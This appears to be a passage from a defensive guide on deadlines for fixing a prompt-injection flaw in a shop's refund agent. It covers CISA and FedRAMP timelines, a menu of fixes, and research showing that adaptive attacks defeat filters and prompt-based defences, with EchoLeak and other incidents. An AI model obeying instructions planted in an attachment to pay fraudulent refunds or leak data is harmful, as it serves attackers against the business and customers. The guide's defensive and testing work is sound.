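In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed the basis for its deadlines for fixing security flaws with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which civilian federal agencies must follow. CISA (2026) wants them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others, partly because attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The directive replaces a 2021 one that, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), gave agencies 14 days to fix most known exploited flaws and six months to fix older ones.

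An agency now answers four yes-or-no questions about each flaw:

- Is it in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the system, as opposed to partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 possible combinations of answers, which reduce to four rows.

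| Yes answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days for known exploitation, 60 for exposure or automation, next major upgrade for total control |
| None | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

If a flaw in the three-day tier is known to have been exploited and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also carry out "forensic triage", a check for signs that someone has already broken in. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) predicts that this check will be based partly on an existing NIST guide on forensics.

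Tenable, a security vendor, and CERT/CC describe the tiers differently. Tenable lists a three-day deadline, with triage, for every known exploited flaw that allows total control. CERT/CC lists 14 days for such a flaw if the system isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated. Tenable also says only flaws with four "no" answers can be deferred, whereas CERT/CC also defers a flaw whose only "yes" is total control. CERT/CC's version is better to use because CERT/CC developed the decision method behind the directive and lists every combination separately, although it refers readers to the directive for the details.

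### Answering the questions for the refund finding

The answer to the first question, whether the flaw is known to be exploited, will always be no, because CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ties known exploitation to a CVE number and the shop's flaw doesn't have one. Even if thieves used the PDF every day, the flaw would not enter the catalogue. CISA also publishes the answers on automation and control by CVE number. Even for flaws that have a number, Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage at only 45.8%, though his employer sells the missing answers.

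Whether the shop's agent is exposed depends on the definition. Tenable asks whether an outsider can reach the system at a routable internet address, which the agent may not have because it collects its messages from a mail server. CERT/CC asks whether untrusted people can access the system over a public network, which fits the agent better. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) counts a flaw as internet-reachable if a harmful payload from the internet can trigger it, even if the flaw is deep inside a private network. Its example is SQL injection into a database with no internet connection of its own. A PDF with hidden instructions works the same way, so the agent should count as exposed.

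The attack is also easy to automate, because a script can keep sending the PDF until it works.

The thief has partial control because they get only a refund. CERT/CC's definition of partial control also includes a low random chance of total control. Teams using it can therefore take a measured success rate into account, which AIVSS doesn't allow, but CERT/CC doesn't specify how low the chance has to be.

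With two yes answers, the deadline for fixing the finding is 14 days. Under Tenable's narrower interpretation of exposure, it would be 60 days. If the shop treated a real theft as known exploitation, it would have three days.

### FedRAMP's matrix

FedRAMP is replacing its 30, 90 and 180 days with a matrix. The provider rates the impact on the agencies that use its service, then decides whether exploitation is likely and whether the flaw is internet-reachable. The top impact rating, N5, means a debilitating effect on more than one agency. N3 means a disruptive effect on one agency, and N2 means only narrow effects. FedRAMP sets these deadlines for Class D, the strictest certification class:

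| Impact | Exploitation likely, reachable | Exploitation likely, not reachable | Exploitation unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

The shortest deadline is 2 days in Class C and 4 days in Classes A and B. Providers deal with flaws below N2 during routine work. Like the detection intervals, all these deadlines are recommendations (a "should"). FedRAMP (2026) stresses that they are maximums and that providers ought to be much faster.

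FedRAMP's deadline for dealing with a flaw runs from the day the provider finishes evaluating it. FedRAMP allows 2 days for the evaluation in Class D and 14 in Class A. A Class A provider could therefore take 18 days over the most serious kind of flaw and still be on time, with 14 days to evaluate it and 4 to deal with it.

A provider can meet the deadline by lowering the impact rating, without removing the flaw. FedRAMP distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the risk partly or fully, from remediation, which eliminates the flaw. A fully mitigated flaw still exists but poses negligible risk. If the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, the provider should remediate it by the catalogue's date even after fully mitigating it.

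FedRAMP's notice of 16 June was less strict. It allowed a provider to mitigate a flaw until it was no longer automatable or internet-reachable, instead of remediating it fully. The final rules came out eight days later, so they are the better guide for flaws in the catalogue.

The matrix becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, as do FedRAMP's detection rules. Agencies must also start meeting CISA's deadlines by that date. FedRAMP had planned to start on 1 June 2027, but CISA's directive forced it to start earlier. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

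Two revisions in October did not change the deadlines. On 5 October FedRAMP (2026) added an N0 rating for flaws that are extremely unlikely to affect agencies, and on 13 October it updated the links between its rules and NIST's controls. In a notice of 10 November, FedRAMP (2026) explained how it would collect reports on providers' progress towards the new rules.

A vendor whose certified cloud service includes an agent will have to evaluate prompt injections under these rules too.

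### One finding, several deadlines

The shop isn't a federal supplier, but it can still work out how the refund finding would be rated. The flaw is reachable and likely to be exploited. Fraudulent refunds of up to $200 are probably a narrow effect (N2), although a small shop might call them disruptive (N3).

| Rule | What decides it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Older FedRAMP rule | Whether the shop uses CVSS or AIVSS 0.8 | 90 or 30 days |
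| BOD 26-04 | Whether reading a stranger's email counts as exposure | 14 or 60 days |
| FedRAMP matrix, Class B | Whether the effect is narrow or disruptive | 96 or 32 days |
| FedRAMP matrix, Class D | Whether the effect is narrow or disruptive | 24 or 8 days |

An organization should choose its rule for setting deadlines before it knows which findings the rule will apply to. Otherwise, a manager who wants a long deadline could find a respectable rule to justify it.

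### Where agents don't fit

These rules are largely designed for cases where someone else has written a patch and the organisation only has to install it in time. With an agent, there may be no patch. The shop's engineers might have to design a fix themselves, or the cause might lie in the model, which only its supplier can change.

A fix for an agent may also lower an attack's success rate without reducing it to zero. Suppose a new filter reduces the PDF's success rate from 3% to 0.5%. Each stolen refund still costs $200, so the impact rating doesn't change. Someone who sent 50 emails would still have a 22% chance of a refund, so the shop would find it hard to defend a claim that exploitation is now unlikely. That claim would extend the Class D deadline for an N2 flaw from 24 days to 192.

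FedRAMP's advice on filters is risky here too. FedRAMP no longer counts a flaw as internet-reachable once the provider filters or otherwise deflects the payloads that trigger it. This makes sense for attacks with a recognisable form, but anyone can reword a prompt injection, and the filter may miss the new version. The shop should keep treating the flaw as reachable unless the agent stops reading attachments altogether.

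Under CISA's directive, an agency can also get more time by taking a system off the public internet. An agent that answers customers' email is useless without email, but the shop can remove one of the agent's other tools, which often achieves the same thing within minutes.

### Separate deadlines for containment, mitigation and remediation

If the shop sets one deadline for everything, it will probably be too long for stopping a theft or too short for redesigning an agent. Separate deadlines for containment, mitigation and remediation work better. Containment stops the harm temporarily, usually by switching something off or handing the work to a person. Mitigation reduces the likelihood of the failure, or the harm it causes, to a level the shop can accept while the agent does its normal job. Remediation removes the failure.

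The table below adapts the published rules to agents by analogy. It isn't a standard, and nobody has tested whether these numbers suit agents. It uses CISA's four questions with changes that make them answerable for a flaw without a CVE:

- Has anyone used this flaw against the shop or, as far as the shop knows, against a similar agent?
- Can text from a stranger trigger it?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
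- Could a single success do serious harm, such as losing more than $5,000 or exposing customers' data?

| Yes answers | Contain within | Mitigate within | Remediate within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four | 12 hours | 3 days | 30 days |
| Two, or known use alone | 2 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| One | 8 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| None | Not needed | Next major release | Next major release |

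The containment times come from the first column of FedRAMP's Class D matrix, the mitigation times from CISA's tiers, and the remediation times from FedRAMP's older rule. The table is stricter than CISA's in two cases. A flaw that is automatable and seriously harmful, but that strangers can't reach, gets 14 days for mitigation instead of 60. A flaw that gets a "yes" only for serious harm gets 60 days, whereas CISA would defer it. The stricter deadlines seem justified because who can reach an agent can easily change. For example, a colleague who connects a supplier's product feed to the knowledge base may give strangers a way in without realising it.

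Nobody publishes a catalogue of attacks on the shop's agent, so the shop has to answer the first question itself. It can search its payment records for refunds that followed an email with an attachment, then check those attachments for hidden text. The shop should do this search, its version of forensic triage, before the containment deadline, because a single match would move the finding up a row.

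If the search finds nothing, the refund finding has two yes answers, for a stranger's text and for automation. If the tester reported it on Monday 2 November, the shop has until 4 November to contain it, 16 November to mitigate it and 31 January to remediate it. The shop could contain the flaw by sending every refund request with an attachment to staff, mitigate it by stripping hidden text, and remediate it by withdrawing the refund tool whenever the agent has opened a stranger's file.

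A team can check its deadlines by estimating how much a thief could take before containment. A thief who sends 50 emails a day at a 3% success rate would take about $300 a day, or $600 over the two days before containment and $4,200 if nothing is done for 14 days. If the refund limit were $20,000, the thief could take $30,000 a day. That finding would have three yes answers, so the 12-hour containment deadline would apply and limit the expected loss to about $15,000.

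Containment also requires staff time to handle the refunds. If that time costs $250 a day, containment pays for itself only if thieves send more than about 42 of these emails a day (250 ÷ (0.03 × 200)). At the higher limit, three emails a week would be enough to justify it. The shop could reasonably skip containment for the $200 version and mitigate it sooner, as long as it watches for a sudden rise in refunds.

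### When the clock starts

A 14-day deadline could start when a tester reports the failure, when someone confirms it, or when someone finishes rating it. The choice can matter more than the number of days. If confirmation takes two days and rating takes another five, starting the 14 days after the rating allows 21 days from the report.

Under FedRAMP's older rule, the time allowed for a fix starts at discovery, while under the new one it starts after evaluation. Starting after evaluation is fairer to the engineers, who can't fix a problem nobody has understood. But it also means a slow evaluation pushes back the deadline, which is presumably why FedRAMP limits how long evaluation should take.

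Findings about agents are especially hard to confirm because the failure may not recur on another try. Suppose an outside researcher sends the shop the PDF and a record of the refund. An employee tries the PDF ten times, sees no refund and closes the report as "can't reproduce", although an attack that works 3% of the time would usually fail ten times in a row. By the rule of three, the employee would need about 100 failed tries before rejecting the report.

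The shop should start all three clocks when it receives the report, and take no more than two days to confirm and rate the finding. Until then, it should treat the finding as belonging in the top row. This resembles FedRAMP's requirement that providers assume an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. An unrated finding stays on the top row's shorter deadlines, so the shop gains no time by delaying the rating. If the report turns out to be false, the shop will have spent a few hours on containment.

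The policy should also set deadlines in calendar days, because attackers can send email at the weekend. A deadline of three working days that starts on a Friday evening runs until Wednesday.

FedRAMP lets providers group related flaws and handle each group as one. The shop should likewise treat rewordings of an attack as part of the original finding, with the same deadline. Otherwise, a tester who slightly changes the PDF on day 13 would give the engineers another 14 days to fix it.

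### What stops or changes the clock

The containment clock should stop when somebody has confirmed on the live agent that the dangerous action no longer runs. The mitigation and remediation clocks should stop when the change is live on every copy of the agent and the agent has passed a retest. Stopping a clock when an engineer merges the code change would be too early, because customers and attackers are still using the old version at that point.

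None of the clocks should pause while the shop waits for a supplier, a budget or a colleague's return from holiday, because the flaw is still open. The shop can grant an exception, with a name and a reason attached, but the time spent waiting should still count.

New facts can change the deadline. Under CISA's directive, as Tenable describes it, the deadline shortens immediately if a flaw enters the catalogue and lengthens if the agency takes the system off the internet. For the shop, a stricter deadline should run from the moment it learns the new fact, unless the old deadline comes first. If it discovers a theft on day 10 of the 14, it has until day 13, but if it discovers the theft on day 12, the deadline stays at day 14. In both cases it has 12 hours for containment.

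### When the fix depends on a supplier

The shop might rent the whole agent from a vendor that rents the model from a developer. A finding then passes through three companies, and the shop can meet its deadline only if their combined time fits within it.

Suppose the shop has promised its management to mitigate findings like this within 14 days. It needs two days to confirm the finding and report it to the vendor, and three days to retest the vendor's fix, which leaves the vendor nine days. If the contract gave the vendor 14 days to match the shop's policy, the shop would be five days late every time the vendor used the full allowance.

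Federal agencies face the same problem, because a deadline binds a contractor only if the contract includes it. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the directive doesn't apply to contractors, but that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate agency systems.

For the shop, the most valuable contract term is probably a switch that it can use itself, without the vendor's permission, to turn off one tool or the whole agent. With that, containment never depends on anyone else. The contract should also cover:

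- a contact who acknowledges urgent reports within a few hours, at weekends too
- a mitigation deadline for each individual finding (not for prompt injection as a class), counted from the shop's report
- the evidence the vendor must supply with a fix, and the shop's right to retest it
- notice if the vendor learns of the same flaw through another customer
- what happens if the vendor is late

The developer of the model is unlikely to agree to any of this for a small customer, and it may not say how long its fixes take, as OpenAI didn't when it updated its browser agent. The shop and its vendor should assume they won't know when a better model will arrive, and choose mitigations that work with the current one. They can still report the finding to the developer, but that report shouldn't count towards any of the three deadlines.

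### Reporting deadlines are separate

Any legal deadline for reporting a flaw is separate from the deadline for fixing it. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available.

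The EU's AI Act also has a rule requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Once the high-risk rules apply to them, providers will generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and less time for the most serious ones.

The refund finding probably triggers neither duty, since only the shop's own tester has used the flaw and a refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. If a thief used it, the vendor might have 24 hours to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, depending on whether its agent counts as a digital product. The shop should ask the vendor and a lawyer in advance which duties could apply. It should also record when it first learned of any real attack, because reporting deadlines usually run from that moment.

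FedRAMP recommends that Class C and D providers treat a reachable flaw as a reportable incident, even before anyone attacks it, if attackers are likely to exploit it and its impact is N4 or N5. The incident lasts until the provider reduces the impact to N3 or below, so a quick mitigation shortens the incident. Every provider must report its work on vulnerabilities at least once a month.

### Whether anyone can work this fast

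In a blog post quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA officials Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring argue that flaws need to be fixed quickly because AI is helping researchers and adversaries find them much faster, while defenders are already struggling to keep up.

Citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, Butera and Spring write that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times CISA's 14-day limit. If that median covers only the flaws that organisations did fix, the typical flaw in the catalogue stayed open even longer.

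Most organisations didn't finish fixing even the flaws that attackers were known to be using. A shorter deadline won't change that unless organisations have less other work to do. CISA reduces that work by letting agencies postpone less urgent fixes. At one large agency it analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait until the next upgrade.

The 1% figure is encouraging, but it comes from a single agency, and an agency with 200,000 open vulnerabilities would still have 2,000 to fix in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA section responsible for the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today.

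None of these figures come from agents. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) argues that most high-risk flaws are on non-critical endpoint machines, which suit automated patching. Qualys sells patching software, but the argument is plausible for office laptops. Agents have no equivalent to automated patching, because each mitigation may need its own design and retest. But switching off an agent's refund tool takes far less time than patching thousands of laptops. Agents may therefore be quicker to contain than ordinary software but slower to remediate, which is another reason to set separate deadlines for containment and remediation.

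The shop should also compare its deadlines with the number of findings it expects. Its tests of 60 cells found 15 kinds of successful attack. If each is a finding with a 14-day deadline and the engineers can mitigate two a week, they will mitigate four on time and need nearly eight weeks to finish all 15. One containment measure, such as having a person approve every refund, could cover all the refund findings and make the wait much less dangerous.

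Deadlines that people can't meet may also push engineers to choose a quick filter over a proper redesign, or to argue a finding down to a lower row. If the shop tests only once a quarter, it would gain more from testing more often than from a shorter deadline, as the exposure-window figures showed.

The shop can test the 12-hour containment deadline before adopting it. Someone announces an imaginary theft on a Saturday, and a colleague times how long it takes to find a person who is allowed to turn off the refund tool and then to confirm that the tool has stopped. If that takes until Monday, the shop needs to change who can turn off the tool before it commits to the deadline.

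## Fixing an agent failure and showing that the fix holds

The shop has two days to contain the refund finding, 14 to mitigate it and 90 to remediate it. It needs more than one fix to meet these deadlines, because the fastest fixes stop the agent from doing part of its job, and fixes that let it keep doing that part take weeks.

### The available fixes, fastest first

The times in this table are rough estimates for a small company that runs its own agent, and they include the tests it needs before releasing the change.

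| Fix | Time | Who can do it | What it breaks | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a tool or the agent | Minutes | Whoever is on call and has the switch | Every task that needs the tool | Containment, or remediation if permanent |
| Cut a permission | Minutes to hours | The administrator of the account or tool | Tasks that need the wider permission | Mitigation, or remediation if the action becomes impossible |
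| Require approval | Hours to a day | The product team, with staff to approve | Speed, and the approvers' other work | Mitigation |
| Roll back a version | Hours to a day | An engineer, if the old version still exists | Improvements made since, including other fixes | Remediation, if the old version lacks the flaw |
| Add a filter | 1 to 3 days | Engineers or the vendor | Genuine messages that look suspicious | Mitigation |
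| Change the prompt | 2 to 3 days | Whoever owns the prompt | Possibly any behaviour | Mitigation |
| Redesign the data flow | 2 to 8 weeks | Engineers and the product owner | Tasks that depend on untrusted text | Remediation |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | The model's developer | Possibly any behaviour | Mitigation |

The switch has to work outside the model. An instruction in the prompt not to pay refunds leaves the tool available to anyone who can persuade the agent to ignore it.

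Editing the prompt takes minutes, but it comes late in the list because an edit about refunds calls for a full test. Prompt editing is also a weak fix. NVIDIA's testers report that the mitigation they see most often is a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging its inputs or outputs. Both measures depend on a language model, so both sometimes fail.

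Retraining a model to fix one failure can make others worse. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which developers trained a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates, and the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite a case in which Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

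### Choosing fixes for the refund finding

On the first day, the shop can send every refund request with an attachment to staff. It can also lower the refund limit with one edit to the tool's code. Cutting the limit from $200 to $20 reduces the expected loss across 50 malicious emails from $300 to $30, although the attack works as often as before.

Rolling back would help only if a recent change introduced the flaw. The tester can check this for $10 by sending the PDF to the previous version 200 times.

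To meet the 14-day deadline, the shop planned to strip hidden text from attachments. It could add an approver, who should see the order record and the original email as well as the agent's summary.

Fixing the failure requires a redesign, so that an agent that has read untrusted data can no longer authorise an important action. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace this principle to Biba's integrity model, an old rule in computer security. For the shop, the software around the model would set a flag when the agent opens a stranger's file and remove the refund tool for the rest of the conversation. If the agent saves a note about the file, any later conversation that loads the note needs the flag too. Otherwise, the thief can spread the attack over two emails.

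This would be an expensive rule for a shop, because customers who want refunds often attach photographs of broken goods. A better rule might be to pay refunds automatically only when the warehouse has scanned a returned parcel. An email can't create that scan, so the rule covers all 30 refund cells and not just the attachments. Staff would handle refunds for lost parcels. A thief could still post back an empty box, but shops have long dealt with that fraud.

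Ready-made systems can enforce limits like these. Progent checks every tool call against privilege rules, and Narisetty and colleagues note that it can be placed between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and checks those records before a tool runs, but the agent must be rewritten to use it. In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used 2.8 times as many input tokens. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently requires more time and tokens.

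The shop should check whom such a system trusts. Most of these systems trust the user's request, but the shop's user is the customer, who may be the thief. A system that derives the permitted actions from the customer's message would treat "please refund me" as permission to pay.

### Why blocking the old attack proves little

Even if the new filter catches the tester's PDF every time, an attacker whose PDF is blocked will write another, and the tester doesn't yet know whether the filter would catch that one.

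*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences, attacking each with a method chosen to suit it. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. One method used the model's internal calculations to improve the attack text, another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model propose variations and keep the best. The researchers also ran a red-teaming contest with more than 500 people. They assumed that the attacker knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power.

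| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective prompt | Over 95% against all three |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% against all three |
| Filtering | Has a separate model flag suspicious text | 71% against PIGuard, over 90% against three others |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | 95% against MELON, over 80% against Data Sentinel |

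Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and one of the trained models had let through 2%. The researchers compared people with the automated search on a subset of scenarios. The search broke 69% of these scenarios, and the people together broke all of them.

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and measures of success. They also don't predict what a thief would achieve. When attacking the filters, the researchers could see each filter's confidence score, which the shop would never show to a customer. Against MELON, success fell from 95% to 76% when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked. The study does establish that the gap between old and new attacks, seen earlier with Gemini, appears across many kinds of defence. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated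 attackers.

All 12 defences try to stop the model from obeying hostile text, or to detect the text or its effects. None puts a fixed limit on what the agent can do.

### What later tests found

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences, including such limits. The attacker was much weaker than the one in the 2025 study. It had six rounds to improve each injection, didn't know which defence it faced, and saw only how often each attempt worked.

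Even so, the filters let through more of the adapted attacks than the fixed ones. With GPT-4o-mini running the agent, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. DataFilter, another filter, let through 12.6% of the fixed attacks and 33.4% of the adapted ones. Progent let through 7.7% of the adapted attacks, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent.

Some of the defences also made agents much worse at ordinary work. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut the completion of harmless tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan, lowered completion by 25 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent lowered it by at most seven points, as did ROPE, which tracks where data came from. Several of the researchers behind AutoDojo also built ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful. CaMeL was the most effective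 defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

The results also depended on how precisely the user had described the task. PIGuard missed 17.3% of the adapted attacks when the user named the action and all its details, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. In the second case, an injection can look like ordinary data instead of a command. The shop's agent works in much the same way, because each customer's email determines what it does next. A filter is therefore likely to block a smaller share of attacks on this agent than it blocks on average in a benchmark.

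Two other 2026 studies also support using controls outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. When ordinary code checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. A program can look for a known secret more easily than it can recognise a dishonest refund request, so the shop's equivalent would check the order and the warehouse scan instead.

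Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open-weight model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tried only one attack template and call the result a single small data point.

The model itself can also become much harder to attack, though a stronger attacker may undo some of the gain. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 attacking agents share notes while they searched for an injection. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

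| Target | Attacking model | Attempts allowed | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 1% |

A tester using an older attacking model would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score, so the record of a retest should name the attacking model and the number of attempts.

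Google's researchers switched off the safeguards that surround the Gemini models in products, so real products may resist attacks better. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those safeguards on, a different attacking model broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The main test is still quite relevant to the shop, because its tool calls were mostly harmless in themselves, as paying a refund normally is for the shop's agent. The target therefore couldn't rely on recognising something malicious. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should perhaps not rely only on hardening the model.

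### The case for a fast partial fix

A filter can still help while engineers work on the redesign. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind quickly, since nobody has built a model that resists all of them.

Researchers built a defence from one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and the researchers used these, together with harmless queries, to train a filter that screens incoming messages. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants not covered in training. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. A simpler defence based on text patterns also worked well on the known kinds but much less well on the variants.

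If the shop got the same 15-fold reduction, the PDF's success rate would fall from 3% to 0.2%, and a thief who sent 50 emails would have a 10% chance of a refund instead of 78%. That would be well worth a few days' work. The comparison is only illustrative, because Peng and colleagues studied jailbreaks of chat models and chose their variants in advance, so nobody tried to get past the new filter after seeing it.

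Rapid response also depends on noticing successful attacks, which the shop can do from its payment records. Someone should review the examples before using them to train a filter, because *Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can corrupt such data, making the filter block harmless messages or miss real attacks.

### A retest in four parts

In its retest, the shop repeats the original attack, tries variants of it, lets a new attacker respond to the fix, and checks that the agent still does its job. At five cents an attempt, the retest costs up to $640 and takes a day of a tester's time.

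| Part | What the tester runs | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | The stored PDF, with a different complaint around it each time | 3,000 | $150 |
| Variants | 300 new attachments, 10 times each | 3,000 | $150 |
| Fresh adaptive attempt | 20 automated searches of up to 300 attempts each, and a day of work by a person | Up to 6,000 | Up to $300, plus the tester |
| Ordinary tasks | 400 genuine emails, before and after the fix | 800 | $40 |

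How many times to rerun the original attack depends on whether the shop wants to show that the fix had any effect or that the remaining success rate is acceptably low. The second and third columns below give the chance that every attempt would fail without a fix. The third uses 1.4%, the bottom of the confidence interval around the shop's 3%. The last column uses the rule of three, except for ten attempts, where it uses the exact formula.

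| Clean attempts | Chance with no fix, if the old rate was 3% | Chance with no fix, if it was 1.4% | 95% upper bound on the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 87% | 26% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 24% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.1% |

A hundred clean attempts would be convincing if the old failure rate was 3%, but the shop doesn't know it that precisely. Three hundred are enough to show that the rate has fallen, but it could still be 1%. Showing that a thief who sends 50 emails has less than a 5% chance of getting a refund takes about 3,000 clean attempts.

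The variants need to be attachments that the engineers haven't seen, since a filter will do well on the examples used to build it. Peng and colleagues kept their training and test attacks separate for the same reason. A language model can write most of the variants, as long as they cover different file types, wordings and technique families. The tester runs each one only ten times, because success rates can differ so much between attachments that variety matters more than repetition. If none of the 300 variants succeeds, at most about 1% of similar attachments would work within ten tries.

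In the fresh adaptive attempt, the tester should know exactly what the engineers changed, as *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends for human testers. A real attacker may not have that information but could work some of it out by trial and error. The tester also needs to be able to send several messages, because in *Adaptive Adversaries* the success rate falls to between 0% and 1% when only the attacker's first turn is counted.

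If all 20 automated searches fail, the upper bound on the share of such searches that would succeed is still 14%. This bound is loose and applies only to this attacker with this budget. More generally, according to the 2025 study, failing to break a defence in a test can't prove that the defence is robust.

To check that the fix hasn't harmed ordinary tasks, the tester replays the same 400 genuine emails before and after it and counts how many the agent handles correctly each time. About half should have harmless attachments, because a fix for attachments will cause most of its errors on those emails. If the agent handled 90% correctly before the fix, chance could move the difference between the two runs by about four percentage points. The test is therefore precise enough to detect most of the losses in the AutoDojo comparison.

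### A rule for closing the finding

The shop can close the refund finding as remediated when all of the following are true:

- the original attack and the variants have caused no refund in 3,000 attempts each
- the fresh adaptive attempt has caused no refund
- the share of ordinary tasks that the agent handles correctly has fallen by no more than five percentage points
- a reviewer has confirmed, in the code that runs on the live agent, that text from an attachment can't trigger a refund

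If the first three are true but the fourth isn't, the shop has mitigated the flaw and the finding stays open. The five points and the 0.1% behind the 3,000 attempts are choices the shop makes before the retest. If each attempt costs much more than five cents, 300 attempts would be reasonable for a fix that the reviewer has confirmed in code, because such a fix tends either to work or to be obviously broken.

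Judging by the studies above, a filter alone will often fail the adaptive part of the retest. The attack that beat it then becomes the original attack in the next retest. The shop can still meet its mitigation deadline by putting an approver behind the filter and testing the two together, counting an attack as successful if it results in a payment.

After a failed retest, engineers should change the fix before testing again, because an unchanged fix can pass by chance. If a filter lets through 0.5% of attacks, a test of 200 attempts will find no successful attacks 37% of the time, and at least one of three such tests will find none 75% of the time.

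A filter that lets through 1 attack in 5,000 is well within the 0.1% limit, yet it would fail the 3,000-attempt test 45% of the time because a single successful attack is enough to fail it. The shop could decide in advance to allow one successful attack, but it would then need about 4,750 attempts to support the same bound.

### How long real fixes have taken

Very few companies publish both the date an agent flaw was reported and the date it was fixed. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak internal documents or messages without the victim clicking anything.

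The security company Aim reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz. A full resolution took five months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said it had affected no customers. Under its own table, the shop would have to mitigate a flaw within three days and remediate it within 30 if strangers could trigger and automate it and it exposed internal data. Microsoft may have reduced the risk much earlier than May, but these accounts don't give a date for any partial fix.

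OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode more quickly. Aurascape, which found the flaw, says OpenAI received the report on 4 August 2025, confirmed it the same day and patched the flaw within two weeks. The flaw affected only temporary virtual machines in a single user's session and exposed no customer data, so it was probably less harmful than EchoLeak and easier to fix.

The largest group of disclosures came in August 2025, when the researcher Johann Rehberger published about one report a day on his site, Embrace the Red. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules among the products covered by mid-month. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) puts the total at more than two dozen previously unknown flaws in coding assistants. Every coding agent Rehberger reviewed had flaws. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025)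 says that many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days, but gives no typical fix time.

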